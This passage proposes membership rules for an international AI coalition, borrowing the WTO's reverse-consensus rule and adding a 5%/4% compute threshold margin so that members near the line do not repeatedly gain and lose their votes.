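In World Trade Organization disputes, a panel's ruling takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it. An AI coalition could treat its yearly list the same way, so that neither Washington nor Beijing could keep a qualified state out alone. The coalition would also need a margin for error, perhaps admitting a state at 5% of world compute and removing it only after two years below 4%. Otherwise a state near the line could gain and lose its vote several times because of small changes in its server count.
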